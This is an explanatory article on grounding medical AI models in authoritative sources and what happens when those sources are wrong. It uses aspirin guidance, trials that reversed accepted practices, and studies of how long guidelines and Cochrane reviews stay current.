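# What grounding an AI model in authoritative sources achieves when the sources are wrong

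## What grounding is, and the ways a source can be wrong

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, learns from an enormous amount of text and can then answer a medical question without consulting any documents. Developers of medical systems often supply documents anyway and instruct the model to answer from them and cite them. This is called grounding. The documents are usually authoritative sources, which are trusted because of who issued them: a cardiology society's guideline, a health agency's web page, or a review from Cochrane, an international network that gathers and evaluates medical studies. In May 2026, Consumer Reports also advised readers, in *Can You Trust AI for Health Questions?*, to tell chatbots to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and reputable journals.

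All of this is sensible as long as the sources are right. Medicine is a good field for examining what happens when they are wrong, because researchers have catalogued accepted practices that later, better trials overturned, and guideline bodies publish changes to their recommendations.

### How a grounded model answers a question

A 62-year-old woman who has never had a heart attack or a stroke might ask a chatbot whether to start taking low-dose aspirin every day. A model answering from memory (also called closed-book answering, or answering from parametric knowledge) composes its reply from its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. Its training text probably included pages both for and against aspirin. The weights hold a blend of those pages, with no record of which page, edition or date contributed what.

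Retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short, adds a search step before the model answers. It remains the usual way to ground a model. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) traces the method to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. For *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 35 medical studies to identify a typical system and then built one, so their design is a good example.

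Developers collect and index the sources before anyone asks a question. Kim and colleagues gathered 23.9 million articles from PubMed, the US database of biomedical literature, along with 18 textbooks, a clinical reference work, Wikipedia, and 723,000 passages from the guidelines of nine organisations. Software splits long documents into passages, and an encoder, which is a small language model, turns each passage into a list of numbers called a vector. Passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The stored vectors form the index.

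When the question about aspirin arrives, the system turns it into a vector too and compares it with those in the index. A common score is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p*:

*q* · *p* / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The score is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Kim and colleagues kept the 16 highest-ranked passages. The system adds these to the prompt with the question and an instruction to give references, and the model writes its answer.

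The model also writes the citations, and nothing in the design guarantees that a citation corresponds to a passage. In this test, 11.1% of the references from GPT-4o and 34.5% of those from the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B matched none of the passages supplied. The researchers looked up a subset of these unmatched references and could not confirm that 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's existed. Both models are now old, but models still compose their citations, so the citations need checking like the rest of the answer.

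Retrieval can also come after the model answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) first let a model answer from memory. Their system then split the answer into single claims, checked each against the five nearest passages from European Society of Cardiology guidelines, and rewrote only the claims that failed. AI agents may search repeatedly, reading one batch of passages before choosing what to look up next. In every version, the answer has to agree with the retrieved text.

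The ranking score is therefore important, but it contains no term for a passage's date, its issuer's standing or its truth. *ClinicBot* (2026), a paper on a guideline-based chatbot, notes that classical retrieval ranks passages by their similarity to the query and that most systems then treat all the evidence equally. Two editions of one guideline share most of their vocabulary, so both will rank well for the same question unless the designers add a filter. Cutting documents into passages can also remove information needed to interpret them. Masimov and colleagues point out that the labels that grade a recommendation are easily separated from their context, so one of their two indexes consisted of 1,035 small passages in which every recommendation kept its labels.

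### How a guideline comes about

Those labels come at the end of a long process, which the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease* (2022) illustrates. The Task Force is a panel that decides which preventive care American patients should get free of charge. Its evidence started with 13 randomised trials of aspirin in people without known cardiovascular disease, with 161,680 participants. The panel had commissioned a systematic review, which means searching for all the relevant studies by a stated method, appraising their quality and, where possible, pooling their results. Pooling 11 trials of low-dose aspirin gave an odds ratio of 0.88 for non-fatal heart attack (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96), so the odds were about 12% lower with aspirin. Deaths did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and bleeding increased. A simulation study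 compared the benefits with the harms by age, sex and level of risk.

From this, the panel concluded that starting has a small net benefit for adults aged 40 to 59 with at least a 10% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years, and it left the decision to the individual (a C recommendation). It recommended against starting for people aged 60 or older, including the woman of 62 (a D recommendation).

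The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues guidance for England, works in a similar way. The *Introduction* to its guideline manual describes an independent committee with at least two lay members. Analysts summarise the evidence for the committee but have no vote. Outside organisations comment on the draft, and staff who took no part in writing it check that the recommendations follow from the evidence.

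Most recommendations carry two ratings that are easy to confuse. Certainty of evidence is how far the panel trusts the studies, and strength of recommendation is how firmly it advises acting on them. *What is GRADE?*, by Siemieniuk and Guyatt for BMJ Best Practice, describes the most widely adopted scheme, which over 100 organisations endorse. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" and observational evidence at "low". The panel can lower the rating for risk of bias, imprecision, inconsistency between studies, indirectness (the studies covered different patients or outcomes from the ones that matter) and publication bias. In rare cases it can raise the rating, such as when an effect is very large. The final rating is high, moderate, low or very low. At "low" the true effect might differ markedly from the estimate, and at "very low" it probably does. Siemieniuk and Guyatt concede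 that the ratings take judgement, and that two people could reasonably rate the same evidence differently.

A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all people would choose the treatment. A weak one, which many bodies call conditional, implies that well-informed people would differ. The World Health Organization (WHO), describing its own method, explains that strength depends on certainty but also on the balance of benefit and harm, patients' values, and resources. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2025) generally advises panels to make strong recommendations only on high or moderate certainty. Panels do not always comply. *Therapeutic management of axial spondyloarthritis*, which summarises a Spanish guideline, allows strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence where benefits clearly outweigh harms or the advice reflects accepted standards of care. In the aspirin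 statement, the same certainty supports opposite advice, since the Task Force had "moderate certainty" of a small benefit from starting below 60 and "moderate certainty" of no net benefit from starting later.

A panel uses a certainty rating to warn readers that it may be wrong, so an answer that omits the rating sounds more certain than the panel was.

Guidelines also need upkeep. NICE's *Surveillance reviews* describes reactive checks, which are prompted by new information, and checks planned in advance for when ongoing research could settle an uncertainty. Either kind can end in an update, a retirement or no action, and the reactive ones are "subject to constraints on capacity". Politics can also interrupt the cycle. The US Task Force typically meets three times a year, but by mid-September 2026 it had not met for a year, as Reuters reported in *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight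 new members to key health committee* (2026). A government shutdown had stopped its November 2025 meeting, and the health department had cancelled another in July 2025. An old date on a recommendation may therefore mean either that the evidence has not changed or that nobody has checked it.

### Four kinds of source error

A source error is a mistake in the document itself, before any search engine or model touches it. There are four kinds.

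1. The source was mistaken when its authors wrote it. A dosing table with the decimal point one place off would be an example.
2. The source fitted the evidence of its day, and new evidence has overtaken it. In 2016 the Task Force recommended aspirin for certain people in their fifties to prevent bowel cancer as well as heart disease, and in 2022 it judged the evidence on bowel cancer inadequate.
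3. The official advice has changed for reasons other than evidence. NICE may remove a recommendation because the medicine has left the market.
4. The source is right in general and wrong for this patient. A standard adult dose can be too high for someone with failing kidneys, and the guideline may not mention kidneys.

Issuers plan for the first kind. NICE's *Updating guideline recommendations*, another chapter of the manual, calls errors found after publication rare. NICE corrects them if they put people at risk, affect people's care, damage NICE's reputation, or significantly alter the meaning of a recommendation. It logs lesser errors and leaves them until the next surveillance review, so a published guideline can contain small mistakes that its issuer already knows about.

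The distinction between a mistaken source and an overtaken one is less clear than the list suggests. The US Preventive Services Task Force's *Aspirin Use for the Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) gave a B recommendation to starting aspirin for people aged 50 to 59 with raised cardiovascular risk, no increased risk of bleeding and a willingness to take it for ten years. A new trial, a fresh analysis of the prevention trials, and longer follow-up of the 39,876 participants in the Women's Health Study later undermined the part about bowel cancer. At 17.5 years that study had shown fewer bowel cancers with aspirin (odds ratio 0.82), but the effect did not persist between 17.5 and 26 years. If aspirin never protected these people from bowel cancer, that part of the 2016 advice was wrong from the start, however faithfully the panel had read its evidence.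 The sensible test is what the issuer could have known at the time, and by that test the advice was overtaken.

When guidance changes without new evidence, "out of date" can mean two different things. An answer is stale if it lags behind the current evidence or the current guidance, which usually agree. But when NICE rewords a recommendation to match a new government policy, on alcohol for example, an answer based on the old text no longer matches the guidance, though the evidence may still fully support it. If an official body ever moved away from the evidence, its newest page would be the misleading one.

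The most common worry among clinicians who talk to the public about chatbots, or at least the easiest to explain, is that a source won't fit the patient. Kisha Davis, a family physician interviewed by Consumer Reports, notes that a chatbot may draw on a valid study that doesn't apply to the person asking. But the source isn't always at fault. The Task Force's aspirin advice explicitly excludes people with a history of gastrointestinal ulcers, so a model that relies on it to recommend aspirin to such a patient has misread a correct document.

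### Telling source error from failures of retrieval and reading

Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passages. In a study by Kim and colleagues, a query about whether poison ivy is contagious returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama-3.1-8B used them in its reply. Reading fails when the passage is sound but the model draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the same study, GPT-4o gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing research on how the body processes the drug. The cited research had used a 400 mg dose but had not examined whether it was safe.

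An error that comes from an old edition can be a retrieval failure or a source error. The US Preventive Services Task Force keeps its *Aspirin Use to Prevent Cardiovascular Disease and Colorectal Cancer* (2016) online with a notice that it is out of date and a pointer to the 2022 version. If the index holds both editions and the search returns a passage from the old one, perhaps with the notice cut off, retrieval has failed. If the Task Force had not yet issued its revision, no search could have found it, and the error would be in the source.

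Better search and more careful reading fix the first two problems. They don't correct errors in the source, and may make their effects worse, because a model that reads a wrong recommendation accurately will repeat it accurately. The model's own knowledge doesn't reliably prevent this either. *MedMeta* (2026), a benchmark on summarising medical studies, cites earlier work in which models often accepted incorrect passages without checking them against what they had learned in training.

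Many tests cannot detect errors in the source because they use the source as the answer key. Imagine 100 yes-or-no questions on which a guideline is right 90 times. A model that always copies the guideline would score 100 with only 90 correct answers, while a model that answered every question correctly would score 90. The test ranks the less accurate model higher, and adding more questions would not fix this.

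The study by Masimov and colleagues is a careful example of testing against the source. They checked every table and figure in their collection by hand against the published guidelines, so that a claim contradicting the collection also contradicts the guideline. This shows whether an answer is faithful to the guideline, but not whether the cardiologists were right. Even faithfulness depends on the edition. When the team audited 606 claims that their checking model had marked as refuted, they found that 37 were mismatches between guideline versions. Kim and colleagues used a broader standard, with doctors grading each statement against an expert's answer and established medical knowledge. Such graders will catch a guideline that the profession already knows to be wrong, but they will miss errors they share with the guideline. Exposing those errors takes outside evidence, such as a later trial.

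### The benefits claimed for grounding

Developers and researchers claim three benefits for grounding. One is fewer errors. Language models produce hallucinations, which are statements that sound plausible but are false or unsupported. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* credits retrieval with reducing them because it gives the model a text to work from. Kim and colleagues did not always find such a reduction. The claim also depends on the standard used to judge errors, since fewer departures from a guideline means fewer errors only where the guideline is right.

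Another is freshness. A model's training stops at some date, and *MRAG* (2026), a benchmark for biomedical retrieval, notes that the training data may lack recent papers and the latest changes to guidelines. Replacing a document in an index is far easier than retraining a model. But the answer can be no fresher than the document, and somebody has to notice when a newer version comes out.

The remaining claim is that people can check the answers. Kim and colleagues note that health professionals routinely consult authoritative sources when a case is uncertain or the stakes are high, and a citation shows them where to look. In 2017 a doctor could have followed a link to the Task Force's aspirin page and confirmed that the chatbot had reported it correctly, including the part about bowel cancer.

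## Trials that overturned accepted medical practices

The Task Force's advice on aspirin and bowel cancer stood for six years, but some other practices stayed in use for decades before a trial contradicted them. A medical reversal is a finding, usually from a better trial, that a practice already in use is no better than doing less or than what it replaced, or sometimes that it does harm. Several groups of researchers have counted reversals, and their counts give a rough idea of how often a document describing accepted practice will turn out to be wrong.

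### Two practices that trials reversed

After a heart attack, some people have premature ventricular contractions, extra heartbeats that start in one of the heart's lower chambers. These people are more likely than others to die suddenly. The drug flecainide suppresses the extra beats, so in the late 1980s doctors often prescribed it after heart attacks. *Identifying Medical Reversals* (Bolder, 2019) takes the story from a book by the physicians Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu, who call this logic "ironclad".

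However, extra heartbeats can accompany sudden death without causing it, and a drug that removes them can affect the heart in other ways. The number of extra beats is a surrogate outcome, a measurement that stands in for what patients care about, in this case survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared flecainide with a placebo and counted deaths. Many cardiologists were so sure the drug saved lives that they refused to let their patients take part.

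The results, published in 1991, showed that flecainide suppressed the extra beats, as expected, but also raised the death rate. Deaths from irregular heart rhythms, from any cardiac event and from all causes increased. The facts behind the old reasoning were still true, so a model answering from a 1988 textbook could have cited each of them accurately and still recommended a drug that made the patient more likely to die.

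The bispectral index monitor is a more recent example. One or two in every thousand patients become aware to some degree during surgery under general anaesthesia. They may hear the surgeons or feel pain, and cannot tell anyone. Bolder puts the US total at 20,000 to 40,000 cases a year, and many of these patients develop post-traumatic stress disorder. The monitor converts the brain's electrical activity into a number from 0 to 100, with higher numbers meaning more awareness. Anaesthetists generally aim for 40 to 60.

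This practice had support from B-Aware, a randomised trial of 2,463 participants, which found in 2004 that the monitor cut the risk of awareness by 82%. The monitor's manufacturer paid for the trial. By July 2007 about half of US operating rooms had one of the devices, although two reports had cast doubt on the readings. In a small study from 2002, 8 of 20 patients showed signs of awareness after doctors inserted a breathing tube, even though all 20 had similar readings of 50 to 60. In 2005 two doctors described a man who remembered agonising pain from an operation during which his reading had never gone above 51. They suspected that the monitor had contributed, because without its reassuring readings the anaesthetist might have given him more anaesthetic.

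Michael Avidan and colleagues then ran two trials in patients at high risk of awareness during anaesthesia, one with 2,000 patients (2008) and one with 6,041 (2011). In the comparison groups, anaesthetists watched the concentration of anaesthetic gas in the patient's breath, which they could measure without the new monitor. Neither trial found the monitor any better than this at preventing awareness.

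The 2004 result may still have been correct. That trial compared the monitor with "routine care", which its report barely described, and a device could improve on loose routine care without being better than careful monitoring of the anesthetic gas. In many reversals, the practice has some effect, but no more than a simpler alternative. Hospitals were also slow to react. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, about 53% of surgical patients had the monitor between January 2013 and October 2014. Some of that use may have been intended to speed up waking, since monitored patients wake two or three minutes sooner.

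### Why weak evidence can look strong

Hormone therapy after menopause failed for a different reason. In 1991 an observational study of 48,470 nurses suggested that it prevented heart disease, and during the 1990s hormones were among the most commonly prescribed drugs. In 2002 the Women's Health Initiative, which had randomly assigned 16,608 women to hormones or placebo, reported more heart disease among those taking hormones. A post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, *The fallacy of using observational study to guide medical treatment* (2021), gives Cifu's explanation that women who sought out hormones may have been younger, thinner and healthier than those who did not. This is confounding, where a difference between the groups other than the treatment produces the result. Random assignment removes it because chance decides who gets the drug.

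A larger observational study measures the same misleading difference more precisely but doesn't correct it. Tatsioni, Bonitsis and Ioannidis (2007) describe two highly cited studies from the 1990s that together followed about 127,000 people and suggested that vitamin E cut the risk of cardiovascular disease by almost half. Later trials contradicted both studies.

Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, compared the 49 studies of treatments from 1990 to 2003 that had been cited more than 1,000 times with later research that was of similar size or larger, or better controlled. Of the 45 that claimed a treatment worked, later research contradicted 7 (16%), found a much weaker effect for another 7, typically half the original or less, and replicated 20. The other 11 had faced no comparable test, so later research contradicted 7 of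 the 34 studies that were retested, or 21%.

Five of the six non-randomised studies were later contradicted or weakened, compared with 9 of the 39 randomised trials, though six is a very small sample. Smaller trials also did worse. Huded, Rosno and Prasad (2013), in *When Research Evidence is Misleading*, give the median size as 624 participants for the trials that failed and 2,165 for those that held up.

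National stroke guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs of people who had just had a stroke, although there was little trial evidence in stroke patients. Squeezing the leg veins is a plausible way to prevent clots, and the stockings had become popular after a trial published in 2000. In 2009, a trial with about 2,500 stroke patients found clots in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't. Adverse events were more common with the stockings, at 5% against 1%.

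### How many practices trials have reversed

The stockings are among the 396 reversals that Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) listed in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*. The team read every original article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and the *Lancet* from 2003 to 2017, and in the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) from 2011 to 2017. Of the 7,036 articles, 3,017 reported a randomised trial of a medical practice. Two readers classified each trial independently, and a third settled their disagreements.

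Of the trials, 1,373 tested new practices, which doctors used only in research, and 1,644 tested established ones. In 1,229 of the trials of established practices, the practice did well or the result was inconclusive, and in 415 it did no better than a lesser or earlier standard of care. The team then looked for a systematic review of each of the 415 and dropped the 19 whose reviews supported the practice.

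The paper reports the 396 reversals as 13% of all the randomised trials, which is the right figure for how often a trial in these journals reverses a practice. The share rises to 24% (396 of 1,644) if we exclude trials of new treatments to measure how often an established practice fails when tested. Systematic reviews confirmed only 209 of the reversals and were inconclusive for 109, and the team found no review for the other 78. Counting only the confirmed reversals lowers the share to 13% of the trials of established practices.

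*A decade of reversal* (Prasad, Vandross and colleagues, 2013) covers the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 reversed it, 138 reaffirmed it and 79 were inconclusive. *Evidence Reversal*, a master's thesis by Qureshi (2017), covers only randomised trials in the same journal from 2000 to 2016. For cancer, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* covers ten years of leading oncology journals.

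| Count | Journals and years | Tests of established practices | Reversals | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | JAMA and *Lancet* 2003–2017, NEJM 2011–2017 | 1,644 | 396 | 24% |
| Prasad and colleagues | NEJM 2001–2010 | 363 | 146 | 40% |
| Qureshi | NEJM 2000–2016 | 611 | about 330 | 54% |
| *The frequency of medical reversals* | Oncology journals 2009–2018 | 495 | 64 | 13% |

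Part of the spread comes from how the papers classified trials. Qureshi sorted them into reversals and reaffirmations, with no inconclusive group. If Prasad and colleagues had left out their 79 inconclusive articles, their share would have been 51%, close to Qureshi's. The choice of journal probably matters too, since Bolder suggests that NEJM may favour provocative findings. Herrera-Perez and colleagues started their NEJM search in 2011 to avoid repeating Prasad's work, so the two counts can be added, giving 542 reversals in 2,007 tests, or 27%.

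A much lower figure comes from primary care. In *Evidence reversals in primary care research*, Ruchon, Grad and colleagues (2021) started with 408 randomised trials from the early 2000s that an alerting service had summarised for family doctors. The service scans 102 journals and picks studies with a low risk of bias that measured outcomes patients care about. In 2019 the researchers compared each trial's finding with the current entry in DynaMed, a clinical reference work, and judged that later evidence had reversed 35 of the findings, or 9%.

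Only 18 of those 35 were treatments that had looked effective and later did not. The other 17 had looked ineffective and later looked effective. For example, a 2003 trial found that the steroid dexamethasone made no important difference to children with sore throats, but a 2009 review of eight trials found that steroids brought pain relief about six hours sooner. A source can therefore be wrong to advise against a treatment as well as to recommend one.

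The 9% and the 24% measure different things. Ruchon and colleagues asked whether the findings of well-conducted trials last. The other teams asked whether practices hold up when tested in a trial, and doctors had adopted many of those practices without one. The 9% is also probably too low, because the study counted a finding as "not reversed" if nobody had tested it again. Three of the researchers are paid to write the summaries, which gives them an interest in a low figure.

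### Whether the counts exaggerate

Steven Novella, a neurologist who edits Science-Based Medicine, points out that when scientists study an established practice, it was probably already in question. Nobody randomises people with type 1 diabetes to go without insulin, for example, so insulin isn't counted among the practices tested. Journals may add to this selection bias by preferring trials that overturn a practice.

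Selection of this kind could make the reported reversal rate much higher than the true one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accepted practices are doubtful and 900 are solid, and that 40% of the doubtful ones and 5% of the solid ones are wrong. If researchers test only the doubtful group, they will report a reversal rate of 40%, while the true rate across all 1,000 is 8.5%.

The real bias is probably smaller than in this example, because researchers are not that good at picking out bad practices. Their studies in NEJM reaffirmed nearly as many practices as they reversed. A practice can also be unsound even if doctors don't doubt it. The cardiologists who kept their patients out of CAST had no doubts about flecainide.

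The way researchers classify a trial can also inflate the count of reversals. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *How to think about medical reversals* (2019), worried that the judgement would rest on statistical significance. It largely does, since Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted a trial as negative if it missed its main goal or failed to show "statistical superiority". One of their reversals is yearly mammography for women in their forties, based on a trial of 160,921 women. Deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the screened group, with a 95% confidence interval from 34% lower to 4% higher, so the result is compatible with either a useful benefit or none. Another reversal is the sleeping pill zopiclone for older people with insomnia, based on a trial in which 16 people took the drug and 12 took a placebo.

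Herrera-Perez and colleagues also defined "established" broadly, as they conceded when peer reviewers asked whether the definition was too permissive. A practice qualified if a guideline had adopted it or if the team could show that anyone used it outside research, so use ranged from occasional to nearly universal. The 396 practices therefore should not all be read as mistaken guidelines. They include wearable fitness trackers for weight loss, which people can buy without consulting a doctor.

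These points all suggest that the counts overstate the true rate. The main counterargument is that much of medicine has never been properly tested, and an untested practice can't be reversed. *Evidence-based de-implementation for contradicted, unproven, and aspiring healthcare practices* (Prasad and Ioannidis, 2014) puts unproven practices in a separate category for this reason. Ioannidis told Ipaktchian (2012) that doctors had long ago adopted many of the practices that later failed, with little or no evidence. Bolder cites the reference work *BMJ Clinical Evidence*, which rated the effectiveness of about half of some 3,000 treatments as unknown.

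Even practices that have been tested in a trial are often not retested. A 2026 research protocol, *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery*, cites a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices reported in leading journals. Researchers had tried to reproduce the result for only 66 of them, and in 56% of those the effects were inconsistent with the original study.

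However, untested practices aren't necessarily wrong. The untested group includes both treatments with obvious benefits, like insulin, and habits that nobody has examined, and the counts can't show how many there are of each.

### An error rate for the average practice

Bolder offers a back-of-the-envelope estimate. If half of treatments are of unknown effectiveness, and 40% of those would fail a trial as they did in NEJM, then trials would eventually reverse 20% of current practice. This assumes that the other half contains no errors at all. A slightly fuller version is

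*e* = *u* × *r* + (1 − *u*) × *k*

where *e* is the overall error rate, *u* is the share of practices without good evidence, *r* is the share of those that would fail a trial, and *k* is the error rate among practices that do have good evidence. For *u*, Bolder's one half will serve. For *k*, the primary care study gives 18 of 408, or about 4%, which is probably an underestimate. The result then depends mostly on *r*. With the oncology figure of 13% the overall rate is about 9%, with the 24% from the three general journals it is about 14%, and with Prasad and colleagues' 40% it is about 22%.

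A reasonable working estimate is therefore that an average accepted practice has a 10% to 20% chance of being wrong. The evidence doesn't support anything more precise, and the true rate could lie outside that range. "Wrong" here mostly means that the practice is no better than a simpler alternative, and only sometimes that it injures people. In *How doctors are betraying the Hippocratic oath*, Harris and Buchbinder cite a higher estimate, that about 30% of medical care is ineffective and another 10% harmful. But that estimate describes care as patients receive it, which can include a sound treatment given to someone who did not need it.

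At any given time, most of these errors have not been discovered. The reversed practices in the oncology journals had been in use for a median of nine years before a trial overturned them, and one had been in use for 50. Until then, honest recommendations to use them could have appeared in up-to-date sources.

Error rates also vary widely around the average, depending on the evidence behind a practice. The rate is probably a few per cent for practices that rest on large randomised trials measuring deaths or symptoms, but it could easily be one in four or worse for those that rest on observational studies, a surrogate outcome or a plausible mechanism.

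## How long guideline recommendations and review conclusions last

A trial can show that a practice was mistaken, but documents that recommend it stay the same until somebody revises them. Some researchers have therefore compared successive versions of a guideline or review, and others have estimated how long one lasts before new evidence calls for an update. Their figures range from under 3% to more than half, mainly because they counted different things.

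### Successive versions of the same guideline

The strictest count of reversals comes from gastroenterology. For *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines*, Gholami, Khan and colleagues (2021) searched the guidelines that 20 societies published from 1990 to 2019 and found 129 topics with at least two versions of a guideline. They counted a reversal only if the latest version advised against a practice that an earlier one had recommended, without recommending anything new in its place. They found 11 reversals, in ten guidelines.

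Two of the 11 concerned pentoxifylline, a drug for severe alcoholic hepatitis (liver inflammation from heavy drinking). In 2010 the American College of Gastroenterology suggested considering it, citing one randomised trial in which fewer patients died on the drug than on placebo. In 2018 the College cited nine trials in which the drug had not improved short-term survival, and said the evidence did not support it. The European liver association recommended the drug in 2012, relying partly on the same early trial, and also dropped it in 2018. Anyone who compared the two guidelines in 2013 would have found that they agreed.

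A few of the 11 reversals fit the definition poorly. For example, in 2014 a Japanese society suggested switching patients from warfarin to heparin before endoscopic procedures with a high risk of bleeding, and in 2018 it suggested continuing warfarin or using a newer anticoagulant. That change looks like a replacement. Also, the 129 are guidelines, each containing many recommendations. If they averaged 20 each, the 11 reversals would be 0.4% of recommendations.

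Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) counted individual recommendations and used a looser test. They took 619 class I recommendations (that a treatment or procedure "should" be given) from 11 US cardiology guidelines published between 1998 and 2007, and looked for each one in the guideline's next version, published between 2006 and 2013. The panels had kept 495 (80.0%), weakened or contradicted 57 (9.2%) and left out 67 (10.8%). The share kept ranged from 15% to 94% between guidelines, but the lowest figure has a confidence interval of 2% to 45%, so it must come from a guideline with few class I recommendations.

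The omissions are hard to interpret because a panel might drop a recommendation when the evidence has weakened, when another guideline now covers the subject, or when the advice has become too obvious to print. Summaries can also confuse omitted recommendations with those that were weakened or reversed. NEJM's *Poor Retention of Guideline Recommendations* (2014), a blog post about this study, gives 20% as the share that "did not appear" in the next guideline, but that figure covers all recommendations that were not retained, and nearly half of them did appear in a weaker or contrary form.

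*Updated recommendations* (Martínez García, McFarlane and colleagues, 2014) followed 1,106 recommendations in nine of England's NICE guidelines from the original version to the first update, a median of 7.2 years later. NICE replaced 78 (7.1%) after reviewing the evidence, deleted 124 (11.2%), and made small amendments to 94 (8.5%) without a review. It reviewed the evidence for another 27 and left them unchanged. Nobody formally reviewed the evidence for the remaining 783 (71%).

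NICE changed 74% of the 105 recommendations that it reviewed and did not delete. The recommendations it did not review probably needed changing much less often, since NICE has reason to review the parts where it expects changes. But the date on an updated guideline is weak evidence of when any one recommendation in it was last reviewed. A guideline dated 2012 could contain advice whose evidence nobody had re-examined since 2004, and a search filter that favors recent documents would treat that advice as new.

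Many of the replacements were minor. The researchers could establish a reason for 33 of the changes, and found that new evidence led to 21 and a change in writing style to 11. One substantive change was in the fertility guideline, which said in 2004 that either of two hormones, human chorionic gonadotrophin or progesterone, would improve pregnancy rates in certain women having IVF. In 2013, after new evidence that only progesterone was useful, NICE advised doctors to offer progesterone. An answer based on the 2004 edition would have been right about progesterone but wrong about human chorionic gonadotrophin.

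### How soon new evidence calls for an update

Comparing versions of a document detects a change only after the issuer has made it. Survival studies estimate when the change became due. They use a method from research on how long patients live, but measure the time until important new evidence arrives instead of the time until death. Documents still current when the study ends contribute the time researchers observed them.

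Shekelle and colleagues (2001), in *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines*, checked whether 17 guidelines from a US federal agency were still current. They surveyed the original panel members and searched for evidence up to March 2000, four to eight years after the guidelines were published, according to *Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines*. About half of the guidelines were out of date after 5.8 years (95% confidence interval 5.0 to 6.6), and a tenth after 3.6 years. The researchers advised that, as a general rule, guidelines should be reassessed every three years.

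The agency's summary, AHRQ (2002), explains what "out of date" meant. Seven guidelines deserved withdrawal, six needed new information appended, three still represented good care, and the team could not decide about one. A guideline went into the withdrawal group if new evidence cast doubt on at least one key recommendation or suggested that it needed an extra one. The heart failure guideline, for example, could have qualified because it lacked a new drug, even if everything in it was still correct.

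Systematic reviews last about as long. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania, Sampson and colleagues, 2007) examined 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures, published from 1995 to 2005, for signals that they needed updating. A signal could be a change in statistical significance, a change of at least 50% in the size of an effect, or new information about harms or effectiveness that would affect doctors' decisions. The median time to a signal was 5.5 years (4.6 to 7.6), but 15% of the reviews had one within a year and 23% within two.

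If documents went out of date at a constant rate, the share still current after *t* years would be

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*m*)

where *m* is the median lifespan. With *m* at 5.5 years, 12% of reviews should have a signal after one year and 22% after two, which is close to what the researchers found. The guidelines do not fit this pattern. With *m* at 5.8 years, a tenth of them should have been out of date within 11 months, but it took 3.6 years. Guidelines therefore seem to have a period of grace after publication, although 17 of them is a small number from which to draw a curve.

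A review may already be out of date when it is published, because months or years can pass between the last literature search and publication. In 7% of cases, a signal for updating had appeared before the review came out. When Shojania and colleagues measured from the end of the search instead, only 4% of reviews had a signal within one year and 11% within two. The search date is therefore a better guide to a review's age than the publication date, which citations usually give.

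Newer estimates for ordinary guidelines are similar. In *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations*, McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues (2024) cite an earlier analysis that gave NICE guidelines a median life of 60 months. They studied 26 living guidelines, for which NICE staff searched for new studies every week and revised the guidelines as evidence arrived. The median lifespan was 739 days for all 1,182 recommendations and 335 days for those about drugs. If a chatbot developer had copied the drug recommendations once a year, about half of them would have been outdated by the time of the next copy.

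These figures measure turnover more than error. An update could be as small as clearer wording or a new link. In addition, 620 of the recommendations were about how to organise services during the pandemic, and NICE often simply withdrew those.

### Changed conclusions in Cochrane reviews

Cochrane reviews are useful here because Cochrane has always intended to update them. Most updates do not change the conclusion. *Investing in updating* (French, McDonald and colleagues, 2005) compared the reviews available in 1998 with their 2002 versions. Of the 254 that had been updated, 23 (9%) had a different conclusion, meaning that the new wording changed the substance or the interpretation. All 23 were among the 137 reviews that had gained new studies, so 17% of that group had a different conclusion.

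The same data show that a signal for updating often appears without a change in the conclusion. In 11 reviews the main result gained or lost statistical significance, which Shojania and colleagues would have counted as a signal, but the conclusion changed in only four of them. Signals still have some predictive value. In *Assessment of a Method To Detect Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews*, Shekelle, Motala and Johnsen compared the priority that a surveillance system had given to each update with what later happened to the conclusions. They found agreement of 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

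Later counts of changed conclusions are lower still. *The epidemiology of systematic review updates* (Bastian, Doust and colleagues, 2019) found a major change in 2.8% of 177 reviews updated in 2003. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* (Bashir, Surian and Dunn, 2018) followed 682 reviews from 2010 until June 2017. Authors had updated 293 of them by then. Of the 204 updates with a pooled result for a main outcome, 8 (4%) had a new conclusion.

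The eight updates that changed a conclusion took a median of 48 months, compared with 33 months for those that did not. Eight is a small number, but it gives no sign that Cochrane's authors were quicker to update the reviews that most needed it. More than half of the 2010 reviews had no update in the period. Bastian and colleagues report that Cochrane first expected annual updates, moved to every two years in 2000, and by 2019 had no default interval. By the end of 2018, the reviews they followed had gone a median of seven years since their last update.

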